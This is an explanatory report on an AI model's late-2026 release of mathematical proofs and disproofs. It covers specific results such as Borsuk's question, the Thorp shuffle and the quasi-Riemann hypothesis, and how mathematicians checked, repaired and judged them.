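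For t = 5 the conjecture is equivalent to the four-colour theorem. Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas proved the case t = 6 in 1993, so any counterexample would need at least seven colours. The internal model's counterexamples show that the conjecture is false in general.

Another disproof in combinatorics concerns a question that Karol Borsuk raised in 1933. He asked whether every bounded set in d-dimensional space can be divided into d + 1 parts of smaller diameter, where the diameter of a set is the largest distance between two of its points. Fewer parts are not always enough. For example, the three corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane must all be in different parts. The answer to Borsuk's question is yes in up to three dimensions.

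Borsuk asked whether every bounded set in n-dimensional space can be divided into n + 1 parts of smaller diameter. Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai surprised mathematicians in 1993 by showing that the answer is no in 1,325 dimensions. Twenty years later, Andriy Bondarenko found a much smaller counterexample, a set of 416 points in 65-dimensional space with only two different distances between them. A part has a smaller diameter than the whole set only if all its points are at the shorter distance from one another, and at most five of the 416 points can be. Dividing the set therefore takes at least 416/5 parts, which rounds up to 84, more than the 66 that Borsuk's question allows.

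Thomas Jenrich soon found that 352 of these points lie in a 64-dimensional space and need at least 71 parts, six more than allowed. That remained the lowest known dimension for a counterexample until October. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists the internal model's counterexample in only nine dimensions, where a counterexample must need at least 11 parts. Dimensions four to eight remain open.

The model's positive result in combinatorics with the largest prize is its proof of Erdős's $5,000 conjecture that every set of positive whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains evenly spaced sequences of any finite length. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask had proved the conjecture for sequences of three numbers in 2020.

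The title of the new result mentions bounds for Szemerédi's theorem, which limits how dense a set can be if it contains no evenly spaced sequence of a given length. A strong enough limit implies Erdős's conjecture. Suppose such a set contains at most 1/j² of the numbers from 2^j up to 2^(j+1). This range has 2^j numbers, each with a reciprocal of at most 1/2^j, so it contributes at most 1/j² to the sum of the set's reciprocals. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, the set's reciprocals have a finite sum. Xie lists the conjecture among five results for which OpenAI's Lean files covered companion material but not the main theorem.

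### The Thorp shuffle

In 1973 the mathematician Edward Thorp described a way to shuffle cards. The dealer cuts the deck into two equal piles and tosses a coin to decide which pile to drop a card from first. The dealer drops the bottom card of that pile, then the bottom card of the other, and repeats this with a new coin toss for each pair of cards. The problem is to determine how many of these shuffles it takes to mix the deck thoroughly.

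A deck of 64 cards has about 2²⁹⁶ possible orders. One shuffle uses 32 coin tosses, so nine shuffles have only 2²⁸⁸ possible outcomes, and at least ten are needed to produce every order. By the same argument, the number of shuffles needed for n cards grows at least in proportion to log n.

The best upper bound was much higher. Ben Morris had proved that a fixed multiple of (log n)³ shuffles is enough if n is a power of 2. For a deck of about a million cards, log₂ n is 20 and its cube is 8,000. The internal model proved that the number of shuffles needed grows logarithmically, which is the rate given by the simple counting argument.

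The question has some practical interest because cryptographers have used the Thorp shuffle to design ciphers that turn, say, one 16-digit payment card number into another. The shuffle suits this use because one can follow a single card through it without shuffling the rest of the deck. More rounds make such a cipher slower, so it is useful to know how many it needs, but a bound that ignores constant factors does not give that number.

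### The Partition Principle

The result on the Partition Principle concerns the foundations of mathematics. The principle states that a set divided into separate, non-empty parts never has more parts than elements. This is obvious for finite sets. For example, if each pupil in a school belongs to one class, the school cannot have more non-empty classes than pupils. For infinite sets, the principle means that one can assign a different element of the set to each part.

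The usual proof of the Partition Principle picks one element from each part. With infinitely many parts and no rule for picking, this requires the axiom of choice, which states that such a selection always exists. Early in the twentieth century, set theorists began to ask whether the Partition Principle also implies the axiom of choice.

Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that the other standard axioms do not imply the axiom of choice. He constructed a model, a mathematical universe in which the other axioms hold and choice fails. But the Partition Principle tends to fail in such models too. For example, we can divide the real numbers into parts by grouping together numbers that differ by a rational number. In some models without choice, this produces strictly more parts than there are real numbers.

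The internal model proved that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice. A mathematician can therefore accept the principle without accepting that one can always choose an element from each of infinitely many nonempty sets. Separating the two statements requires a model of set theory in which the principle holds but the axiom fails.

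## Reading and checking the proofs: October to December

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates for 42 per cent of the 372 results, or about 156. People had to check the other 216 or so by reading the proofs. OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection*.

### Certificates at the release and since

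In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, put the share at about a third, which would be about 124 results. The two counts may refer to different days. OpenAI had said it would add certificates as it obtained them, so it could have added some in the four days between the release and Leech and colleagues' count.

Whether a result had a certificate did not depend on how famous it was. The Unique Games Conjecture and the theorem on Thompson's group F had one, but the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties did not. This is probably partly because some fields need many definitions and background theorems that Mathlib lacked.

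Nobody appears to have published a newer total. The share has probably risen, and some results, such as the four-dimensional Kakeya theorem, no longer need their own certificates.

### Comparing a formal statement with the original problem

When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a good example of how a reader can check this. For the zeta function alone, a simplified version of the theorem fits on one line:

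`theorem quasi_riemann (s : ℂ) (h : 7/8 < s.re) : riemannZeta s ≠ 0`

It means that if s is a complex number with a real part greater than 7/8, the zeta function is not 0 at s.

The reader first looks at the assumptions, which are in brackets before the last colon. An extra assumption could turn the theorem into a special case or make it worthless. For example, if the line also required the real part of s to be below 1/2, the theorem would be trivially true, because no number would meet both conditions.

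Lean treats 7/8 as an ordinary fraction here because it is compared with a real number. If Lean were dividing natural numbers, it would round down and 7/8 would be 0.

The definitions usually take the longest to check. Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta` looks nothing like the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, but Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals this sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. Only one function has both properties away from that point, so the reader doesn't need to study how Mathlib constructs it. The zeta function is infinite at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib assigns it a value of about −0.98 there, which causes no problem here because it is not 0.

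OpenAI's full statement uses the same Mathlib function, so a specialist can check it quickly. Checking takes much longer when the Lean files define new objects.

The formal statement can also cover less than the manuscript, as it does for Mahler's conjecture, where the certificate covers only symmetric bodies. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, mentions a similar concern about Navier–Stokes, that Lean had verified a weaker claim than the one OpenAI first wrote. A weaker formal statement could still settle the Clay Institute's problem, because OpenAI's manuscript describes the blowup in more detail than the problem requires. Anyone who wanted to use the omitted detail would have to check it in the manuscript.

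### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A single wrong sign can invalidate a proof. For example, if an argument depends on the terms 5 and −5 cancelling, but the second is really +5, the sum is 10 instead of 0.

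One of the withdrawn manuscripts, "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture in eight complex dimensions. Weil classes pass Hodge's test, but mathematicians often cannot show that they come from polynomial equations. The manuscript is dated 18 September, three days before OpenAI said that the internal model had resolved more than 100 problems. That total may therefore include at least one failed proof.

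Leech and colleagues reported that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by 10 October. A repair corrects the argument and keeps the theorem, sometimes in a slightly different form. For example, a proof that divides both sides of an equation by x fails when x is 0, but the author may be able to treat that case separately.

If each concerns a different manuscript, the three withdrawals and 14 repairs affect about 2 per cent of the total. The true error rate is probably higher, because most of the manuscripts had had few readers after four days. OpenAI records changes in a history file in the repository, but nobody appears to have published a later count.

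Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics, and there is good evidence for this. The startup Axiom Math recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's proof fills tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers and described the errors as minor and correctable. The three withdrawals were more serious because OpenAI had no working proofs to replace the withdrawn ones.

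### Why the manuscripts were hard to read

On 24 October, Abhinav Nellore, Johannes Schmitt, Soledad Villar and Rachel Ward started a public project to rewrite the manuscripts. They gave two reasons in *oai-math-revised* (2026): the texts can be difficult to understand, and their citations can be incomplete.

The Unique Games proof is an example of the first problem. Even Dana Moshkovitz and her colleagues took about three weeks to find a simple description of the model's new code. Human authors usually put such a description in the introduction, so that readers know what the technical steps are for.

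Missing citations are unfair to earlier authors and also make a proof harder to follow. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem does not cite the work of Thanases Pheidas. A reader who knew that work would have recognised the proof's plan, but others had to work it out from the details.

Readers also had no author to ask. AGMAI points out that mathematicians regularly give seminars and answer colleagues' questions after making a major advance. OpenAI's staff could hardly have done this for 372 results in 17 fields.

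Many mathematicians were therefore reluctant to comment. The founders of MathHelm (2026), a forum that opened in November for discussing AI-generated papers, found the collection intimidating and often presented differently from ordinary papers. One founder wanted to discuss the manuscripts with colleagues but hesitated to speak before feeling sure, and sometimes did not know whom to ask.

The forum's seven-member scientific committee, chaired by Xinyi Yuan of Peking University, invites researchers to register under their real names and post even small observations, such as an explanation of a single step. This suits the October release because a specialist who has checked ten pages can save the next reader from starting again. The committee stresses that mathematicians have no obligation to check AI-generated papers, so coverage depends on what volunteers find interesting. The rewriting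 project has the same weakness. Obscure results without a certificate are the least likely to attract readers, although they most need checking.

### The release compared with the advisory group's requests

OpenAI wrote on 6 October that it had drawn on the advisory group's recommendations. It followed some of them only in part and rejected the most fundamental one.

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
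|---|---|
| The model's name | Called it an internal frontier model |
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each proof | Published them for 10 of the 372 results |
| The time and computing cost of each proof | Gave one average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| How the company chose the problems, and how many comparable ones its models failed to solve | Gave the number of problems tried, about 4,000, but not how hard they were |
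| Lean proofs as far as possible | Published certificates for many results and promised more |
| Readable papers that cite related work | Promised improvements in future releases |
| Repositories that no AI company controls | Used GitHub, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Money for studying the proofs, distributed by existing nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
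| An end to testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said that it was important to continue |

Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI's name for the ten summaries, "reasoning traces", because each one is a compressed account of the model's attempts.

GitHub does not meet the group's condition for a repository because its owner, Microsoft, develops AI models. However, OpenAI published a protocol for revising papers and a record of changes, which made the three withdrawals visible within a day. This met one purpose of the request, to let readers see when a paper had changed.

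OpenAI promised to fund workshops but did not say how much it would give, when, or who would choose the recipients. It said it would share more details in the near future.

The recommendations also call for fair access to the technology, to prevent a worldwide hierarchy in science, according to the logician Alonso's summary in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026). In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published on 16 November, OpenAI promised up to 200,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT. The next round offers 50,000 grants, first come, first served, each for one researcher and up to two collaborators. The grants provide ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription than the Pro service that OpenAI used to describe the computing behind an average result. They do not include the internal model, so they help mathematicians to study the proofs but not to repeat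 the experiment.

### Shepherds for the next results

OpenAI tried a different procedure for three further results, which it announced on 26 October. It had proved the local smoothing conjecture and disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3SAT takes exponential time. It had also proved that certain quantum field theories exist mathematically, including quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force.

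OpenAI now described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", each organising a group to understand a new result, and let them advise on how to release it. According to Pearl, OpenAI often chose scholars whose work its models had built on. Such scholars are the most likely to notice a missing citation, and they can explain the older ideas in a proof.

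The mathematics and computer science results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI posted the Exponential Time Hypothesis manuscript on GitHub. The physicists decided to hold back the AI-generated text and write up the result themselves. This should produce a better paper, but until it appears, nobody outside the group can check the proof. Outsiders had been in the same position after OpenAI's announcement of 21 September.

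OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of shepherds influences who gets involved first and creates "asymmetry of information". A mathematician the company does not choose may spend weeks on a question whose answer the shepherds already know. Pearl compared an extreme version of the plan to the warlord in *Mad Max: Fury Road* who rations water to his subjects. The comparison is exaggerated, since OpenAI published two of the three results immediately, but the company still decides who sees unpublished proofs.

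The advisory group had asked companies to turn their proofs into conventional papers, but OpenAI's plan was for academics to do much of this work. OpenAI said it did not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, which leaves more credit for the people who explain them.

### Automatic formalization

The remaining proofs may get certificates much sooner than seemed likely in the summer, because AI systems have become far better at translating ordinary proofs into Lean. In a paper in May, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but the paper was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. In early September, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that the translation was sound. By 9 November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours.

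In November, Axiom announced formalizations of the classification of finite simple groups, the Weil conjectures, seven chapters of a textbook on cluster algebras, and the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. Such libraries should make it easier to formalize OpenAI's manuscripts, because they can supply many of the proofs of older theorems that a certificate for a new theorem has to include. The certificate for the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, includes such proofs.

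Formalizing a proof can settle doubts that human readers have left unresolved for years. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (for example, 11 = 3 + 3 + 5). He had to correct the proof, which eventually ran to more than 500 pages. A formal check confirmed the theorem on 10 November 2026.

Trying to formalize the three withdrawn manuscripts would have exposed the sign error before publication. But even a successful formalization does not explain why a proof works.

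### Harvard's summit and credit for explanations

Mathematicians have had little career incentive to explain a machine's proof, since hiring committees mainly reward new theorems. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss how the profession should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends placing less value on being first to prove a result, especially when AI tools can easily find the argument. It counts turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics as an important contribution.

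The recommendation applies only to verified proofs, which matters because more than half of the October results had no complete certificate. A mathematician who starts rewriting an unverified proof may find that it is wrong. Finding the error would be useful, but it would not produce the kind of paper the recommendation describes.

The participants also want mathematicians to get credit for independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with AI results. This would help people like Fei, Minzer and Wang, who proved a theorem on 4-to-1 games. The participants recommend that authors who use a theorem cite whichever account of it will help the reader most, so someone who needs the theorem on Thompson's group F could cite Kim and Lodha's short proof.

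Harvard CMSA treats formal proof as a supplement to existing practice. Authors should still understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for them, even when a computer has checked the proofs. The participants also suggest that departments temporarily accept job applications without plans for future research, presumably because applicants can't predict which problems AI will solve next. These suggestions aren't binding on universities, and the participants acknowledge that many of the changes may mean more work for faculty at first.

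Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 372 results have a human-written exposition. The results on Thompson's group F and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis do, and a 19 October post on Terence Tao's blog sketches the argument about Siegel zeros. Xie's AI-assisted survey covers about a tenth of the release.

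## Which results mathematicians called important and which routine

Mathematicians often disagreed about how important the internal model's results were because they used different standards. Some considered how famous the problem was, while others considered how much followed from its solution, how new the ideas in the proof were, or how good a journal would accept it.

### Four measures of importance

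On 8 September, Tao (2026) explained why most open problems are not worth anyone's time. Open problems are easy to pose. One could ask for the 10^10^10th digit of π, for example, but mathematicians would learn nothing from the answer. A good problem leads to new insights or connects with other questions, and is neither too easy nor hopeless with known techniques. A problem's fame is only a rough guide to whether it has these qualities.

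| Result | Fame of the problem | What follows from the theorem | New ideas in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an external force | Millennium Prize Problem | Little so far, because the unforced question remains open | Pulses that sustain a collapsing vortex |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Known mainly as a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis | Many theorems that previously needed the full hypothesis | A new combination of existing tools |
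| Unique Games Conjecture | Among the best known in theoretical computer science | The best possible approximation ratios for a whole class of problems | A new kind of code |
| L = RL = BPL | Well known to complexity theorists | Coin flips save at most a constant factor of memory | One short random seed for all stages |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | A variant of a problem from Hilbert's list of 1900 | Inspired a stronger theorem within weeks | Partly a plan from 2000 |
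| Thompson's group F | Among the best known in group theory | Further properties of F and its algebras | A map from 1983 in an unexpected role |

Navier–Stokes has the most famous name in the table and the fewest consequences. The Unique Games theorem does well in all three columns.

There is little evidence for the fourth measure, the journal, because OpenAI did not submit the manuscripts to journals and so there are no referees' reports to compare. Henry Wilton criticised this decision in Proofs and Prompts. Editors also consider how well a paper explains its argument, and many of the manuscripts would do badly on this. Wilton found that their quality varied wildly. In messages published by Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz said of the Unique Games manuscript that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". A leading journal might well reject that text but accept a clear human account of the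 same theorem.

### Verdicts on the quasi-Riemann proof

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis received the highest praise. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human who had done the same would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). He was apparently referring to this proof, since it is the only one the newspaper's summary names. The Fields Medal goes to mathematicians under 40, usually for several years of work, so winning it for a single theorem would be extraordinary.

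Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that the proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis was "the most significant AI-for-math achievement so far, by quite a margin". AI had already solved a Millennium Prize Problem by then, so he was ranking the weaker result well above a full solution to another famous problem. That ranking makes sense if consequences matter more than fame. Maksym Radziwiłł called the implications "staggering" because most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis need only the weaker version. The proof uses his own techniques, but number theorists with no such connection were just as impressed.

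Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, wrote that nobody had imagined a partial result this strong being proved before the Riemann hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had assumed that any method powerful enough to keep the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the critical strip would also put them on its middle line. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had regarded the theorem as "complete science fiction".

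Other verdicts concerned the whole release. Aaronson called 6 October "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history". Leech and colleagues suggested it was perhaps the biggest, citing Levent Alpöge and the number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo. As an alternative, they quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt's phrase "the most significant measure of the impact of […] a technology over a decade", which describes the release mainly as evidence about AI. They rated at least three of the 372 results at "Fields Medal level".

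Nearly all these people reacted within days. Wilton had not yet looked at any of the proofs in detail and expected checking and digesting them to take months. The early verdicts are therefore mostly about the theorems rather than the quality of the proofs.

### Known ideas in new combinations

Sceptics have long suspected that language models only rearrange what they have read. Aaronson (2026) ironically used a well-known 2021 phrase for this, "stochastic parrots", in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proofs in the October release can be used to test a more careful version of the suspicion, that the internal model combined known ideas without adding any of its own.

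The quasi-Riemann proof fits this description well. Alexander Dunn, whose work it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine. To rate its originality, Leech and colleagues quoted an X user who found "nothing much", though they added a question mark. But the explicit formulas that Dunn and Radziwiłł contributed had been public since 2021 and no number theorist had used them this way, so it was evidently very hard to see that the pieces fit together.

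The Unique Games proof is harder to describe as recombination. Most of it consists of theorems that people had already proved, but the crucial code was missing from the literature, and experts had been looking for something like it since at least 2018. Moshkovitz, who knew the existing codes well, called the new one "alien craziness" and thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from it. Like almost any human invention in mathematics, the code can be broken down into familiar parts, such as a quadratic formula and a tree, so a definition of recombination that covers it would leave very little that counts as new.

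Aaronson also pointed to the manuscript on matrix multiplication, which he said takes a completely different approach from earlier work. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers refined one family of methods and lowered the exponent from about 2.376 to 2.371, whereas the internal model's manuscript gives 2.25.

Roman Sauer's reaction in Proofs and Prompts suggests that a solution can be original even when it recombines known ideas. He repeated the old observation that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. The model had used one of his own tricks in two very different problems, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

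Litt has compared AI mathematics to the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books. Calegari used the comparison on Persiflage when he discussed the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, saying that Alpöge had found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf. He later conceded that this made Alpöge sound too passive. The comparison is useful because it shows that an idea can exist without anyone understanding it. For several weeks after the release, the new code was in a public file but did not affect how complexity theorists thought, because they had not yet worked out what it was.

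### Results that specialists expected

Mathematicians can be confident of an answer for decades without being able to prove it. Aaronson wrote that the truth of L = BPL "was never in serious doubt". Moshkovitz had never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, but many of her colleagues had.

For two other results on Aaronson's list, people had already covered much of the distance.

- **Parity and shallow quantum circuits.** The parity of a string of bits says whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. The model proved that quantum circuits of a type called QAC⁰, which have a fixed number of layers however long the input is, cannot compute parity with polynomially many gates. The question dated from 1999, and Aaronson wrote that many of his colleagues had been closing in on it. The corresponding theorem for ordinary circuits dates from the early 1980s.
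- **Randomized and quantum queries.** A query looks up one bit of the input. For yes-or-no questions that make sense for every input, a randomized algorithm may need many more queries than a quantum one, and the problem is to find the largest possible gap. In 1998, when Aaronson became interested in it, researchers knew only that the best exponent was between 2 and 6. They later narrowed this to between 3 and 4, and the model showed that it is essentially 4. If a quantum algorithm needs 100 queries, for example, the gap can be almost 100 million randomized queries instead of the million that people had already established, ignoring constants.

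In group theory, Xiaolei Wu wrote in Proofs and Prompts that the counterexample to the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture was "not so surprising, perhaps". The conjecture says that a group's algebraic dimension always equals its geometric dimension. The only case left open was whether a group could have algebraic dimension 2 and geometric dimension 3. Mladen Bestvina and Noel Brady had shown in 1997 that either this conjecture or J. H. C. Whitehead's conjecture must be false, so group theorists had good reason to expect a counterexample to one of them. Wu was relieved that the Whitehead conjecture had survived, but he still wanted to know how the model had found the counterexample.

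Wu also noticed that some people were calling the solved problems in their own fields unimportant. He did not name the people or the problems. Such a judgement is more convincing if someone made it before the solution appeared, because people are tempted to play down a problem after a machine has solved it. Wu had tried many times to use ChatGPT to settle the question about Thompson's group F, so he clearly thought it worth solving. Wilton listed several problems from the release that he cared about a lot and said there were at least ten more. His list included the Cannon conjecture, which concerns groups that resemble the symmetries of three-dimensional hyperbolic space.

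Aaronson's examples show that a result can be "expected" because people believe it is true or because a proof seems near. Nobody doubted L = BPL, but progress towards a proof had been slow for decades. For the parity problem, human researchers might have finished the proof themselves before long. The model's contribution looks routine only when a proof already seemed near.

### Counting how often papers mention a problem

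djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on 2 December, replaces individual opinions with a count. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 fell in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The average before 2026 was therefore less than one a year, and the recent rate is at least 70 times higher.

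The internal model did not solve all of the 32. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy AI help and solutions from other companies' models, such as Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (ProofAtlas, 2026) counts 90 of its 500 problems as solved, or 18 per cent. If the October release solved the same share of djbinder's top 100, it would account for roughly 18 of the 32. But the two lists rank problems differently, and the 90 may include special cases, so the true number could be well above or below that.

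djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, and found no support for it. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The AI figure agrees with the 21 per cent that Leech and colleagues found for the whole October release.

Mentions are a reasonable sign that mathematicians care about a problem, especially since most of the papers appeared before anybody knew which problems AI would solve. But they measure a problem's fame more than its consequences. A mention counts the same whether a theorem depends on the conjecture or the author only wanted a more interesting introduction. Old problems also have had longer to collect mentions, and problems in large fields have more papers to collect them from.

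Counting mentions can understate the importance of a problem like the area law for two-dimensional quantum systems. Under this law, if the system's energy levels meet a certain condition, the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows with the length of the region's edge. A square of 100 by 100 particles contains 10,000 particles but has only about 400 on its edge, so the law greatly restricts how complicated such a system can be. Aaronson called the model's proof a solution to one of the main open problems in Hamiltonian complexity, the study of how hard it is to compute the properties of quantum systems. Because the field is small, even a central problem can have far fewer mentions than a middling conjecture in number theory.

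A list of famous problems is also a poor way to measure partial answers. The quasi-Riemann theorem did not settle the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in October, so a strict count of solved problems would have excluded the result that specialists admired most. Counting how often a proof is mentioned doesn't show whether it contains a new idea.

### The Association for Human Mathematics

Some mathematicians objected to the release regardless of how important the results were. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote in a statement condemning OpenAI, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Many people on social media mocked the statement, and Aaronson asked his readers to imagine G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent Hardy pages of unfamiliar formulas in 1913.

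Aaronson noted that the association speaks only for its members. He agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, especially on safety, but he considered it "totally untenable" to demand that nobody solve open problems with AI. He argued that the demand protects mathematicians' careers and that its supporters had not explained how it would benefit the public. He also argued that mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve, including a corporation people hate, and that a ban would be impossible to enforce once anyone with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription has similar abilities.

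The last reason is the hardest to answer. The first is weaker, because other mathematicians offered an argument that goes beyond their own careers. Wilton wrote in Proofs and Prompts that open problems are a resource, built up by mathematicians over decades or centuries, that gives the field structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. A month earlier, Tao had compared good problems to drinking water, which can run short in a country surrounded by ocean, and warned that AI was using up the supply in a way that could not be renewed.

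djbinder's comparison with the board game Go helps to explain the worry. Professional Go players can keep competing with each other although machines play better, but a theorem stays proved, so the next doctoral student cannot make a name by proving it first. Henry Bradford feared that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the subject. If that happened, fewer people would be able to understand the machines' proofs, and Aaronson himself wants human understanding to stay at the centre of mathematics.

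None of this shows that OpenAI should have kept the solutions secret, since it would have been odd for mathematicians to keep working on questions a company had already answered. The argument is better for influencing which problems companies try and how much warning they give than for stopping them altogether. Nicholas Williams said that mathematicians also have to decide which conjectures are good. New conjectures could replace some of the lost problems, although according to Tao, good ones are hard to find.

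### How later AI results changed the comparison

Several of the September results became less important before most mathematicians had time to read them. In October, OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how strongly waves can concentrate over a period of time. That proof made the internal model's Kakeya theorems for three and four dimensions special cases of a more general result, so they are now of interest mainly for their methods.

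VP ≠ VNP had a similar effect on a result about the permanent. For a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Changing b to −b turns the determinant into the permanent, so a determinant of the same size is enough. Expressing the permanent of a larger n-by-n matrix takes a bigger determinant, and the best earlier lower bound on its size grew like n². The internal model improved this to n³, and on 7 October Aaronson listed the result among the "treasures" he planned to study.

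On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) recounts that computer scientists had treated this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The result means that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Because determinants are easy to compute, the size of the determinant needed to express the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of n. The September bound had been the best known for less than two months.

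The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis made the Unique Games theorem more important. Many hardness results had assumed the hypothesis and no longer show that the problems they cover are hard. The consequences of the Unique Games theorem assume only P ≠ NP, so they still hold.

The greatest change came with the Riemann hypothesis. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had called 6 October "arguably the most earth-shattering event in the entire history of mathematics". Six weeks later, in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) considered giving that title to 20 November instead. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that until November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easier for it. That suspicion fits the October release, in which OpenAI published 372 results after trying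 about 4,000 problems, but not the Riemann hypothesis, which people had often named in advance as a test.

The quasi-Riemann proof had at least prepared some experts for a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At a dinner on 19 November, the night before Aaronson learned of the full proof, somebody asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He said not to be sure of that, because AI had already shown that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the middle line.

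The theorems on Unique Games, L = RL = BPL, unitary synthesis and Thompson's group F do not follow from any of these later results, but mathematicians had a growing number of other results to attend to. On 8 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he could no longer devote a post to every long-standing problem that AI solved. He made an exception for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2009. Its proof rules out a class of quantum speedups that he said most of his colleagues had never believed in.
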